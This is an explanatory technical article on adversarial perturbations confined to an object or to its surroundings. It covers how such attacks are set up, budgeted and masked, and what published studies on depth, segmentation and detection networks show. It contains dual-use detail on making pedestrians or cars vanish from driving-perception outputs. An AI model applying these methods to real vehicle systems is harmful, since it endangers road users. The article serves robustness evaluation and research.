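# Adversarial perturbations confined to an object or to its surroundings: how the tests are set up and what they show about a vision model

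## Adversarial perturbations, object masks and what it means to hide an object

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, computed to make a neural network produce a wrong output. Most studies let the attacker alter every pixel. With billboards in mind, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, asked whether an attacker could make a car vanish from a model's output by changing only the rest of the picture. The models they tested estimated distance from a single photograph. Changing only the surroundings removed parts of an object from the output, but not all of it.

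Any vision model can be tested to see whether changes to an object's surroundings hide the object. This matters in practice because someone who cannot touch a car may still control a wall or a sign near it. The test can also reveal what the model relies on. If changing only the surroundings removes an object from the model's output, the model was taking some of its evidence for that object from the context, meaning everything in the image other than the object itself. A companion test lets the attacker change only the object's own pixels. Perturbations confined to the object are called inside-only, and those confined to the context are called outside-only.

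The perturbation region is the set of pixels the attacker may change, and the target region is the part of the output the attacker wants to change. When an attacker alters a billboard to hide a car, the perturbation region is the billboard and the target region is the car's place in the output, so the two regions do not overlap.

### Budgets and projected gradient descent

A digital colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. The budget is the largest change the attacker may make to any of these values. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The budget is written as a fraction because software usually rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, where 8/255 is about 0.031. If δ is the perturbation and ε the budget, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the maximum norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry in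 δ.

Changes this small are hard to see but can still alter a model's output a lot. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of a dog in which no colour value changed by 10 or more. The attacked segmentation network labelled one part of the picture "train" and another "person".

The maximum norm does not depend on how many pixels change. A perturbation that moves one pixel by 8 has the same maximum norm as one that moves every pixel by 8, so under a fixed limit on the norm, a larger perturbation region lets the attacker change more pixels.

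The usual way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, promoted as a general test of robustness. It goes like this:

1. Choose a score that rises as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants, and start from the image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction that would raise the score.
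3. Move every pixel value one small step in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed beyond the budget, then return to step 2.

As a formula, with $L$ for the score, α for the step size and Π for the pulling back (the "projection"), each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right).$$

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. Seven steps in one direction would move a value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget. Wong and colleagues used a similar method that starts from the unchanged image and follows the gradient itself instead of its sign.

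Mądry and colleagues restarted their gradient-based search for perturbations 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, and the final scores clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that the method rarely misses a much better perturbation that another gradient-based search would have found, though they allow that isolated better solutions may exist. A successful search therefore proves that a perturbation can hide the car, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor.

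### Patches, and what the attacker knows

A bounded perturbation requires access to the image's pixel values, so it is hard to apply with only a printer. A patch is limited to a small area instead, and the pixels inside that area may take any valid value. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) describes a perturbation as added to the image and a patch as replacing part of it. The patch in that paper measured 100 by 100 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, under 6% of the area.

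The idea goes back to *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which presented printable patches that make a classifier output a chosen class regardless of the other items in view. Each patch was universal, meaning that it worked across many scenes, whereas Wong and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each image. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that a printed patch must still work after being printed and photographed, and under changes of viewpoint, distance and lighting. Designers usually optimise the patch over many simulated versions of those changes.

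A "patch" can be on the target object or near it, and *AdvScene* uses the word for both. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) mentions earlier attacks of both kinds: stickers on a stop sign that made it read as a speed limit, and a small visible blob on the background. The stickers are an inside-only patch and the blob is an outside-only one. How much a pixel may change is a separate choice from which pixels may change, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing results.

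An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradients for projected gradient descent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most query it and read the answers. Those answers may include confidence scores or only the final label. Recent query methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. In another black-box method, called transfer, the attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute model and hopes that it works on the real one.

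Attacks are more effective when the attacker knows the model's weights. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% on images perturbed by seven steps of projected gradient descent on the network itself, but only to 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy.

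The white-box setting is the sensible default for comparing inside-only with outside-only perturbations. The comparison is meant to measure what the model depends on, and when a black-box attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the model doesn't depend on the perturbed pixels or the attacker knew too little about the model.

### Masks, boxes and receptive fields

An object mask is a binary map M that is 1 on the pixels of the chosen object and 0 elsewhere. Wong and colleagues took their masks from a driving dataset with labelled outlines. Some masks covered a whole category, such as every vehicle in view, and others covered a single instance, such as one pedestrian. The instance mask is the relevant kind for hiding one object.

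Many datasets offer only bounding boxes, upright rectangles drawn around each object. A box is less precise than a mask because it usually includes some background. A cyclist, for example, fills perhaps half of the box, and the rest is road and sky. An attacker who must stay outside the box therefore can't alter the background closest to the object, while one who may use the whole box can alter some background that a mask would have excluded.

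Whether a pixel outside the object can affect a given output of the network depends on that output's receptive field, the set of input pixels that can influence it. In a convolutional network, where each layer combines small neighbourhoods of the layer below, this set can be limited to part of the image. One layer of 3-by-3 filters gives a receptive field 3 pixels wide, two layers give 5, and twenty give 41. Sub-sampling, which shrinks the image between layers, widens the receptive field much faster. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the growth from extra layers as linear and the growth from sub-sampling as multiplicative. A perturbation entirely outside the receptive field cannot change the output, whatever the budget.

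Luo and colleagues showed that pixels at the centre of the theoretical receptive field influence the output far more than those at the edge, because many more paths through the network connect them to it. Their simplest case is a one-dimensional network with ten layers, each of which adds up two neighbouring values. The output depends on eleven input pixels, whose weights are binomial coefficients ranging from 1 at either end to 252 in the middle. In simplified networks of this sort, the region with non-negligible influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, so it becomes a smaller share of the theoretical receptive field as layers are added. In trained networks, the region is larger than at the start of training.

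One might conclude that distant pixels are harmless in practice. That does not follow, because an attacker can push a great many of them at once. To a first approximation, the most that a budget ε can add to the attacker's score is

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \in R} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where R is the perturbation region. A thousand pixel values with a hundredth of the influence of a central one add up to ten central ones. The surroundings of an object usually contain many more pixels than the object does.

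Modern networks tend to have large receptive fields by design. R-CNN, an early detector, cut out each candidate region and classified it separately, so the rest of the scene could not affect the result. Saha and colleagues contrast it with faster detectors such as YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN, which process the whole image in one pass. They write that the final units in YOLO and most of the others have receptive fields that span the entire image. In a standard vision transformer, the design behind many newer models, information from any part of the image can reach any other part in the first layer.

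It is reasonable for a detector to rely on context. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Connecting the Dots* that a stop sign tends to come with a stop line and a crossing. A detector that learns such regularities will find more stop signs. The paper distinguishes an object's relations to other objects, to the nearby background and to the whole scene. It also includes relations between different regions of the same object, which fall outside "context" as defined here. But an attacker who controls the surroundings can exploit a model's reliance on context.

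### What counts as hidden

Hiding an object means making the model's output omit it even though a person can plainly see it. The form of the omission depends on the task. In three of the tasks, as Xie and colleagues describe them, the network classifies a set of targets, and only the kind of target differs.

An image classifier assigns one label to the whole image, so the only way to hide a car is to change the label "car" to something else. Hiding the car is therefore the same as mislabelling it. A classification result can show that the model no longer recognised the car, but not that it predicted empty road in its place.

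In object detection, the attack targets candidate boxes, and an object is hidden when the output contains no box for it. According to Li and colleagues, this can happen either because the confidence score drops too low or because the detector mistakes the region for background. The attacker has to deal with every candidate that covers the object, and the perturbation can cause the detector to propose new ones. Xie and colleagues got around this problem by attacking a denser set of candidates, around 3,000 per image instead of 300.

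Semantic segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, so hiding a pedestrian means making the network label the pedestrian's pixels as road, pavement or whatever else surrounds them. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) gave each pixel that the network had labelled "pedestrian" a new target, the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. All other pixels had to keep the labels the network had given them. This is difficult because neighbouring outputs have overlapping receptive fields, so a change that corrects one pixel's label may spoil another's. Metzen and colleagues used a weight to set the balance between removing pedestrians and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

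Hiding an object from a depth prediction model needs a different definition, because the model outputs a distance at each pixel and there is no label to change. Wong and colleagues defined removal as deleting the predicted distances inside the object mask and filling the hole by interpolating from the values along its contour. The target is a guess, because the true depth behind the object is unknown. Removal can also be partial, leaving half a cyclist in the predicted depth map, for example.

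Hiding an object from a detector is different from making the detector mislabel it or report objects that aren't there. *TOG* (2020) illustrates all three attacks on one photograph of a person on a bicycle. After the vanishing attack, the detector found neither the person nor the bicycle. After the mislabelling attack, the boxes stayed in place but the labels read "dog" and "horse". After the fabrication attack, the detector returned many high-confidence boxes where there were no objects.

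These outcomes are easy to confuse in a table of results, though they look different in a picture. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) notes that the false negative rate, the share of real objects that the detector fails to report correctly, rises under both vanishing and mislabelling. Mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, also falls when an attack only adds false boxes. To avoid this, Saha and colleagues discarded false detections at the location of their patch before computing the score.

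For each box, YOLO multiplies an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, by the probability of each category given that it does. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes a vanishing attack that works through objectness. Saha and colleagues left objectness alone and lowered only the probability of the chosen category. Their measure would count an attack as a success if a pedestrian's box survived under another category, though under the definition used here that pedestrian is mislabelled, not hidden.

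## Defining the two constraints so that they can be compared

Wong and colleagues wrote both constraints with the same object mask M. Let ∘ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel, so that M∘δ is the part of the perturbation on the object and (1 − M)∘δ is the part on the context. An inside-only perturbation satisfies

$$\|M\circ\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \|(1-M)\circ\delta\|_\infty = 0,$$

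and an outside-only perturbation satisfies

$$\|(1-M)\circ\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \|M\circ\delta\|_\infty = 0.$$

In the paper, v is the perturbation and ξ is the budget. The first condition in each pair is the ordinary budget. The second forbids any change in the other region, because a maximum norm of zero means every entry is zero.

Together the two regions cover the whole image without overlapping, so any full-image perturbation within the budget is the sum of one inside-only and one outside-only perturbation. The full-image attack is therefore the natural third test.

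### One mask for the pixels, another for the output

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, gave a more general form. One mask marks the perturbation region, and a second, the fooling mask, marks the target region. Call them P and F. (Their own letter for the first is M, which would clash with the object mask.) The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

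$$\sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\big(y^{t}_j,\, f(x+P\circ\delta)_j\big) \;+ \sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(y_j,\, f(x+P\circ\delta)_j\big)$$

while P∘δ stays within the budget. Here f(·)ⱼ is the network's prediction at pixel j, and J is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from a given label. The label yᵗⱼ is the one the attacker wants, and yⱼ is the one the network gave on the clean image. The first sum pulls the target region towards its new labels, and the second holds the rest of the output in place.

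Nakka and Salzmann call an attack indirect when P∘F = 0, meaning that no pixel belongs to both masks. An outside-only attack that hides a pedestrian sets P = 1 − M and F = M, while an inside-only attack that does so sets both P and F to M. An indirect attack can also use an inside-only perturbation, for example by altering a pedestrian to change the label of the road nearby.

In the main experiment, P covered every pixel of the static classes, such as road and buildings, and F covered every pixel of the movable ones, such as cars and people. This is stricter than an outside-only test on a single car, where the attacker may also alter the other cars in view.

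The second sum constrains the outside-only attacker more, because that attacker has to change the road's pixels without changing their labels. The inside-only attacker mostly changes pixels whose labels are supposed to change. Nakka and Salzmann noticed that the gradients for preserving labels could outweigh the gradients for changing them, so they ignored any pixel that already had its desired label with a confidence of at least 0.3. A different threshold, or a different weight on the second sum, could make the same network look more or less vulnerable to outside-only perturbations.

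Masking the loss is different from masking the perturbation. Setting F to the object limits what the attacker tries to change in the output, but the attacker can still change pixels anywhere. In their first removal experiment, Wong and colleagues used M only to build the target depth map, in which the person was missing, so the perturbation could cover the whole image. Most of it fell on the person, so in a picture it looks much like an inside-only perturbation, but some of it lay elsewhere, and the attack may have depended on that part. They confined the perturbation itself in their next experiment. The two set-ups are easy to confuse, and papers call both "localised" attacks, so a reader has to check whether the mask multiplies the pixel changes or only the loss.

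Masking out the background removes the context, whereas an inside-only test leaves it present and unaltered. For example, Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, trained and tested some classifiers on objects cut out and placed on a dark background.

### Drawing the boundary

Borji compared bounding boxes with masks on 1,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, with one object per picture. The box took up about 32.7% of the image and the object filled about 58.1% of the box, so the object covered roughly 19% of the image. An attacker confined to the box could therefore change 1.7 times as many pixels as one confined to the mask, and an attacker kept out of the box could change about a sixth fewer pixels than one kept out of the mask.

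"Foreground" is an even looser term. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, used object masks for one of their three datasets. For the other two, they used a model that predicts where people look, and counted a pixel as foreground if its predicted attention was above the midpoint between the lowest and highest values in the image. Their foreground tended to fill 50 to 60% of the picture, so it probably included much that an object mask would leave out.

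The source of the mask also matters. Nakka and Salzmann took their regions from the network's own predictions on the clean image, not from human labels. If the network labels the edge of a car as road, those pixels count as context, and an outside-only attacker is allowed to alter them even though they belong to the car.

Even a careful hand-drawn outline is uncertain by a pixel or so, because pixels on the edge mix light from the object with light from whatever is behind it. A square object that covers 2% of a 640×192 image, the image size Wong and colleagues used, has about 2,458 pixels and is about 50 pixels wide. Growing its mask by one pixel on every side would add around 200 pixels, or 8% of its area. A cyclist of the same area has a longer outline, so the share would be larger.

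These edge pixels may matter more than most. When Wong and colleagues perturbed images to make whole scenes look nearer or farther to the networks, the perturbations were typically concentrated along object boundaries, and they concluded that the networks rely heavily on edges to judge scale. If the object mask is slightly too small, a perturbation meant to be confined to the surroundings might succeed by changing the object's edge.

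The remedy is to erode the mask (shave off its outermost pixels) for the inside-only test and dilate it (add a border) for the outside-only test. This leaves a thin ring that neither attack may change. The full-image attack should also leave the ring unchanged, so that it covers exactly the other two regions combined. Nakka and Salzmann also tried much wider gaps, keeping the perturbation at least 50, 100 or 150 pixels from any movable object in images 1,024 pixels wide. Such wide gaps test how far the influence of the context reaches, whereas a gap of one or two pixels guards against labelling errors.

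Resizing can also move the boundary. Wong and colleagues shrank their driving photographs from about 1242×375 to 640×192, so each new pixel covers almost two original pixels in each direction. The mask has to shrink too, and ordinary interpolation gives it fractional values along the outline. Rounding these values shifts the outline by up to half a new pixel, or about one original pixel.

Perturbing the full-size photograph before shrinking it creates another problem. Some of the network's input pixels then blend values from both sides of the object's outline, so a perturbation confined to the surroundings can leak onto the object's edge. The simplest safeguard is to add the perturbation at the network's input size, using a mask of the same size. A final check should confirm that the perturbed image matches the clean image exactly throughout the forbidden region.

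### Applying the mask during the search

The attacker can apply the mask at every step of the search or only once at the end. Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, apply it at every step. Leaving out some refinements, each round of their attack computes

$$\delta^{t+1} = P\circ\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g^{t}),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big),$$

where g is the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to lower and "clip" is the projection onto the budget. Each new gradient then comes from an image that already obeys the constraint, so the search looks for changes that work on their own. If the attack begins from random noise, the mask must cover that noise as well.

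Masking at the end means finding a perturbation for the full image and then erasing the part outside the chosen region. This is a weaker test than restricting the search to that region from the start, because the remaining part was optimized to work together with the erased part and may fail where a restricted search would succeed. The two procedures give the same result for the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, because it uses only the gradient at the clean image. They can give different results for attacks that take several steps.

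A mask can also take values between 0 and 1. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural AE*, used such a mask to attack printed stop signs. They multiplied the perturbation at each pixel by the mask value there and optimised the mask and the perturbation together, with a penalty on large masks. The mask started at 1 on the red of the sign and 0 on the white letters and border, where changes are easiest to see. In an attack with a budget, a mask value of 0.5 would halve the budget at that pixel.

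Soft masks help make a perturbation less conspicuous, but they are poorly suited to comparing the two constraints. When the attack optimises the mask, it also determines the size of the perturbed region, so an experimenter cannot hold that size equal across two tests. Any mask value above zero on the wrong side of the object's outline also breaks the constraint.

Tong and colleagues gave the object and its surroundings separate budgets:

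$$\|M\circ\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{in}},\qquad \|(1-M)\circ\delta\|\le\varepsilon_{\text{out}}.$$

Setting ε_out to zero gives the inside-only constraint, and setting ε_in to zero gives the outside-only one. One example allows changes of up to 4/255 on the foreground and 20/255 on the background, on the reasoning that people pay less attention to the background and so find changes there less suspicious. In another, changing the background around some bears by up to 40/255 leaves the bears easy to recognise, while the same change on the bears makes them more ambiguous.

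In each round, the algorithm splits the perturbation into its two parts, takes a step with each and brings each back within its own budget. It adds the parts together before computing the next gradient. An optional term discourages changes likely to draw attention to the background.

A classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes fell below 10% accuracy under an attack with limits of 2 on the foreground and 20 on the background, even though it had been adversarially trained (trained on perturbed images). Both limits are in the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Because the attacker could change both regions, this result doesn't show how much the background contributed by itself. Running the same attack with the foreground limit set to zero would measure that.

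### Equal budgets are not equal power

Giving both attackers the same budget per pixel favours the one with more pixels. In a 640×192 image, an object covering 2% of the 122,880 pixels has about 2,458, and its surroundings have about 120,422, or 49 times as many. When all three colour values of n pixels change by the full budget ε, the Euclidean norm of the perturbation is ε√(3n), so the outside-only attacker can reach √49 = 7 times the norm. With a budget of 0.02, the largest that Wong and colleagues used, the maximum norms are about 1.7 inside the object and 12.0 outside it.

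There are several ways to correct for this:

- Dividing the outside budget by 7, from 0.02 to about 0.003, makes the largest Euclidean norms equal.
- Restricting the outside-only attacker to 2,458 context pixels makes the areas equal, though the result then depends on which pixels the experimenter picks.
- Limiting the Euclidean norm directly gives both attackers the same total change to spend, and a larger region only adds choice about where to spend it. Nakka and Salzmann ran attacks with this kind of limit as well as with the maximum norm.

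Equal budgets per pixel are reasonable for testing whether someone could hide a car without touching it, because the larger area is a real advantage for that attacker. If the aim is to find out which parts of the image the network relies on, it is better to match area or Euclidean norm as well. Otherwise, perturbing the surroundings may have more effect merely because they contain 49 times as many pixels as the object.

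The two budgets must also be in the same units. Many networks standardise their input by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.23 for each colour in the values Tong and colleagues list. A budget of 0.02 applied after that step equals less than 0.005 in the original pixel values. Nakka and Salzmann avoided the problem by treating standardisation as part of the network and perturbing images whose values ran from 0 to 1.

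Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, measured how much less effective an attack becomes as its region shrinks. They attacked InceptionV3, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, on 50 photographs, confining the perturbation to smaller and smaller areas at the centre of the image. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the one-step attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises the Euclidean size of the perturbation instead of capping the change to each pixel.

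| Mask setting | PGD, cap of 0.02 | Carlini–Wagner, no cap | One step, cap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (whole image) | 100% | 82% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 88% | 72% |
| 0.50 | 84% | 82% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 72% | 22% |

PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks counted as successful if they produced a wrong label within 250 steps. The one-step attack only had to cut the classifier's confidence by at least half, so the last column is not comparable with the other two. The rise from 82% to 88% for Carlini–Wagner is a difference of three photographs out of 50.

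Carlini–Wagner probably held up better because it can make larger changes when it has fewer pixels. At the smallest mask, the spread between its largest and smallest pixel changes had more than doubled. This explanation is tentative because Reddy and Gujral report that the spread nearly quadrupled for PGD, which is hard to reconcile with steps of 0.01 under a cap of 0.02.

The mask settings in Reddy and Gujral's experiment appear to be fractions of the image's width and height, although the paper describes them as the fraction of active pixels. In the one-step attack, nearly every pixel value inside the mask moves by the same amount, so the average change over the whole image should be proportional to the area inside the mask. At the settings of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, that average fell by 43%, 74% and 94%, leaving 57%, 26% and 6%, which is close to the squares of the settings (56%, 25% and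 6%). The "quarter" mask therefore probably covered about 6% of the image, and the fall to 36% would then be the result of losing 94% of the pixels, not 75%. Since the masks were placed at the centre of the picture and did not follow the outline of an object, the experiment measures the effect of area and is not an inside-only test.

Small regions also take longer to attack. With the smallest mask, PGD needed about 24 times as many steps as on the whole image, and Carlini–Wagner about 7 times as many. If both constrained attacks stop after the same number of steps, the one with the smaller region may not have finished. Wong and colleagues ran 500 steps for each image, while Nakka and Salzmann allowed at most 100 and stopped early once 90% of the targeted pixels had changed as intended. Stopping at 90% hides differences among strong attacks, because they all finish near that level.

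Attacks on two regions can still differ in success rate when the area and budget are the same. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 1,532 pixels, about 1% of the image, in an attack on a model that matches pictures with text. Both used a maximum change of 0.25 and the same number and size of steps. The attack produced the label the attacker had chosen 83.4% of the time when the pixels formed a fixed X across the image, and 94.4% of the time when they were the pixels with the largest gradients.

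### A first-order estimate

The gradient makes it possible to estimate what each region can contribute before running an attack. Let L be the score that the attacker wants to raise and gᵢ its gradient at pixel value i of the clean image. For small changes,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

If δᵢ must be zero outside the perturbation region R and lie between −ε and ε inside it, each term of the sum is at most ε|gᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum by setting δᵢ to ε where the gradient is positive and to −ε where it is negative. This is the step the fast gradient sign method takes. The largest change in the score is therefore about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over R.

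Suppose that a network labels a pedestrian correctly and that the attacker must raise the score by 1.0 to flip the label. Let the absolute gradients add up to 20 over the pedestrian and 24 over the surroundings. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the estimate gives the following:

| Perturbation region | Sum of absolute gradients | Largest change in score | Budget needed to reach 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
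| Pedestrian only | 20 | 0.63 | 12.8/255 |
| Surroundings only | 24 | 0.75 | 10.6/255 |
| Whole image | 44 | 1.38 | 5.8/255 |

At 8/255 both constrained attacks fail but the full-image attack succeeds, so someone who ran only the constrained attacks might wrongly conclude that the network was safe at this budget. The last column shows how far each attack is from succeeding, which is more informative than whether it succeeds at one budget. It is therefore worth running every test at several budgets, as Wong and colleagues did with four values from 0.002 to 0.02.

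The example also shows why a region can have the larger total gradient but the smaller average. If the pedestrian covers 2% of the image, the average gradient per pixel is about 41 times as large on the pedestrian as on the surroundings, but the surroundings have the larger total because they contain 49 times as many pixels. Attacking the surroundings is therefore slightly more effective at this budget.

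The estimate becomes unreliable as the budget grows because the gradient changes when the pixels do, which is why projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient at every step. If the gradient changes smoothly, at a rate of at most β, the error is at most (β/2)‖δ‖₂², where ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of the perturbation. In the 2% example, the outside-only perturbation can have 7 times the norm of the object-only one, so the limit on its error is 49 times as large. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit, but the estimate is better supported for the object than for its surroundings.

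Adding 0.63 and 0.75 to get 1.38 also assumes that the two parts of the perturbation don't interact. In a real network, a change to the road might strengthen or partly cancel the effect of a change to the pedestrian.

A pixel at the limit of its range can change in only one direction. A white pixel at 255 cannot get brighter, so it contributes nothing if brightening it would raise the score. In a picture with a large overexposed sky, perturbing the surroundings may therefore change the score less than their gradients suggest.

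The estimate is for a single score, but hiding an object in a segmentation or depth map means changing hundreds or thousands of outputs while preserving the rest. One perturbation has to do all of this at once, so applying the estimate to each output separately will usually overstate the attack's strength.

A gradient at or near zero can also have two different causes. A pixel outside the receptive field has a gradient of exactly zero because it cannot affect the output. But when the network gives its answer a probability near 1, small changes anywhere in the image barely alter that probability, so the gradients can be close to zero even though a larger change would flip the label. Computing the gradient on the network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, avoids most of this second problem.

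## Removing a person from a predicted depth map

Wong and colleagues ran the inside-only and outside-only tests on the same people in street photographs, with full access to the depth network, Monodepth2. This network is trained on pairs of photographs taken side by side instead of on measured distances, and then estimates depth from a single photograph. They used a version that gives depth in metres.

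The photographs were 200 scenes from KITTI, a collection recorded from a moving car, at 640×192 pixels. Each attack ran for 500 steps and took about 12 seconds. The largest budget, 0.02, lets a colour value change by about 5 of its 255 levels. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of images. Twenty pairs included an image perturbed at this budget, and viewers spotted an average of one. Those perturbations rescaled or flipped the predicted depth of the whole scene, but the ones that removed people were limited to the same budget.

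### The target depth map

Wong and colleagues built the target for a removal from the network's own prediction f(x) on the clean image:

$$d^{t} = (1-M)\circ f(x) + M\circ d_M.$$

The target depth map equals the original prediction outside the object mask M and d_M inside it, where d_M is a linear interpolation between the depths predicted along the person's contour.

Suppose that the network places a pedestrian at 10 m, and that the depths on the contour are 20 m on the left and 30 m on the right. Halfway across the pedestrian, the target is 25 m. The attack tries to reduce the relative error, which is the gap between prediction and target divided by the target. Before the attack it is

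$$\frac{|10-25|}{25} = 0.6.$$

If the attack moves the prediction from 10 m to 18 m, the error falls to |18 − 25|/25 = 0.28. The prediction has moved only 8 of the 15 metres needed, so the pedestrian still stands out from the background and the removal is partial.

Averaging this error over the pedestrian can hide whether the attack erased part of the person and left the rest at the right distance, or moved the whole person to a wrong distance. If half of the pixels reach a target of 25 m and the other half stay at 10 m, the average is 0.30, almost the same as when every pixel sits at 18 m. An average over the full image is even less informative. A pedestrian who fills 2% of the picture contributes only 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 to it before any attack, so even an attack that failed completely would look like an error of about 1%.

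A real contour has many more than two depths on it. Around the feet it usually runs along road about as far away as the pedestrian, and around the head it borders something more distant. The target therefore requires little change at the feet and a lot at the head. Any mistakes in the original prediction also carry over to the target, such as depth that blurs across the pedestrian's edge.

The segmentation attack by Xie and colleagues pushes each prediction away from its old label as well as towards the new one. This works for labels because lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the others. With distances it can overshoot, since pushing a prediction away from 10 m may carry it past a target of 25 m. When Wong and colleagues tried adding the push to attacks that rescale whole scenes, it consistently gave larger errors than pulling the prediction towards the target alone,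 so they left it out.

Because the error is relative, a one-metre mistake adds 0.20 on road 5 m away but only 0.04 where the target depth is 25 m. This makes it even harder for an attacker who can perturb only the surroundings to alter the nearby road's pixels without disturbing its predicted depth.

### Three attacks on the same people

In the published examples, perturbations that could alter any part of the image completely removed the chosen pedestrians and cyclists from the predicted depth map, leaving a clear road. The paper's supplement has more examples. In one, several pedestrians disappear while another stays. In another, a truck and a car on the right disappear while the cars in the middle of the road remain.

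Perturbations confined to the person removed some people completely from the depth map, including one cyclist. In other cases, they removed only the outer part of the person.

Perturbing only the pixels outside a person removed parts of the person from the predicted depth map, but some of the person remained in every example. This partly answers the billboard question, though that question was about a car and the examples show people.

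People may be harder to remove than other objects. In a separate experiment, Wong and colleagues tried to change the predicted depth of every object in one category by 10%. The predictions missed the target depth by about 1% for vehicles and vegetation but by about 6% for people and traffic signs. An attack that did nothing would miss by about 10%, so the attack on people achieved less than half of the intended change. Perturbing only the surroundings of a car might therefore remove more of it, but the published examples don't test that.

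Wong and colleagues inferred from the constrained attacks that the network uses global context to predict an object's depth. The outside-only result supports this directly, since the person's own pixels never changed. The inside-only failures are weaker support. The untouched context may have kept the person in the depth map, or a change of 5 levels over the few pixels a person covers may have been too weak.

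### How much the examples establish

Wong and colleagues show the constrained removals in a handful of pictures and report no success rate. One reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper was published, noted that some experiments lacked quantitative results and described inside-only removal as "not always possible, qualitatively harder". The area chair asked Wong and colleagues to add the numbers from their reply to the reviewers. The published version has error curves for rescaling and flipping scenes and for rescaling categories, but none for the constrained removals.

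The supplement doesn't fill this gap, because its extra examples of removal all let the attacker change the whole image, and its section on failure cases covers only rescaling and vertical flips. The authors also picked the examples by hand from thousands of possible objects. The few pictures can show that an outside-only attack is able to remove part of a person, but not how often it does so, how much of the person usually disappears, or whether it works better or worse on average than an inside-only attack.

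A count would have been easy to define. For every labelled person in the 200 scenes, one could report the share of the person's pixels whose predicted depth ends up within 10% of the target (22.5 m to 27.5 m in the example above) under each of the three perturbation regions. Repeating the count at all four budgets would show whether the inside-only attack was limited by its budget. The attacks should also leave a thin ring along each person's outline unchanged, which Wong and colleagues' constraints did not require.

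The attack was also too slow to use frame by frame on a moving car. Computing the perturbation for one photograph took 12 seconds, in which time a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 167 metres.

The perturbations did not transfer between networks either. Wong and colleagues tested this on Monodepth2, its predecessor Monodepth, and PackNet, which has a different design. They used perturbations that rescale the whole scene, so the test doesn't show whether removals transfer. Between the two Monodepth networks, which are similar, transfer got worse as the budget grew, perhaps because the stronger perturbations fitted one network too closely. But a single perturbation computed for both networks worked about as well on each as one computed for that network alone. The failure to transfer is therefore weak protection if the attacker can guess which networks are in use.

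An attacker also doesn't necessarily need the network's weights. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2021) used an evolutionary search, which tries many candidate perturbations, to make a shelf and a door disappear from the predicted depth of real indoor scenes. The search had difficulty with a sofa, and the results suggested that tall rectangular objects are the easiest to attack.

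### Depth from two cameras

A stereo network compares two photographs from cameras a known distance apart. Nearby points shift more between the two images than distant ones, and this shift, called disparity, gives the depth. If an object has enough visible texture, its own pixels determine its distance. The network then shouldn't need the object's surroundings, so one might expect it to resist perturbations confined to them.

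Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), in *Stereopagnosia*, attacked three stereo networks on KITTI with the same four budgets as the single-image study. They counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%. At a budget of 0.02, the share of wrong pixels rose as follows:

| Network | No attack | One step | 40 steps |
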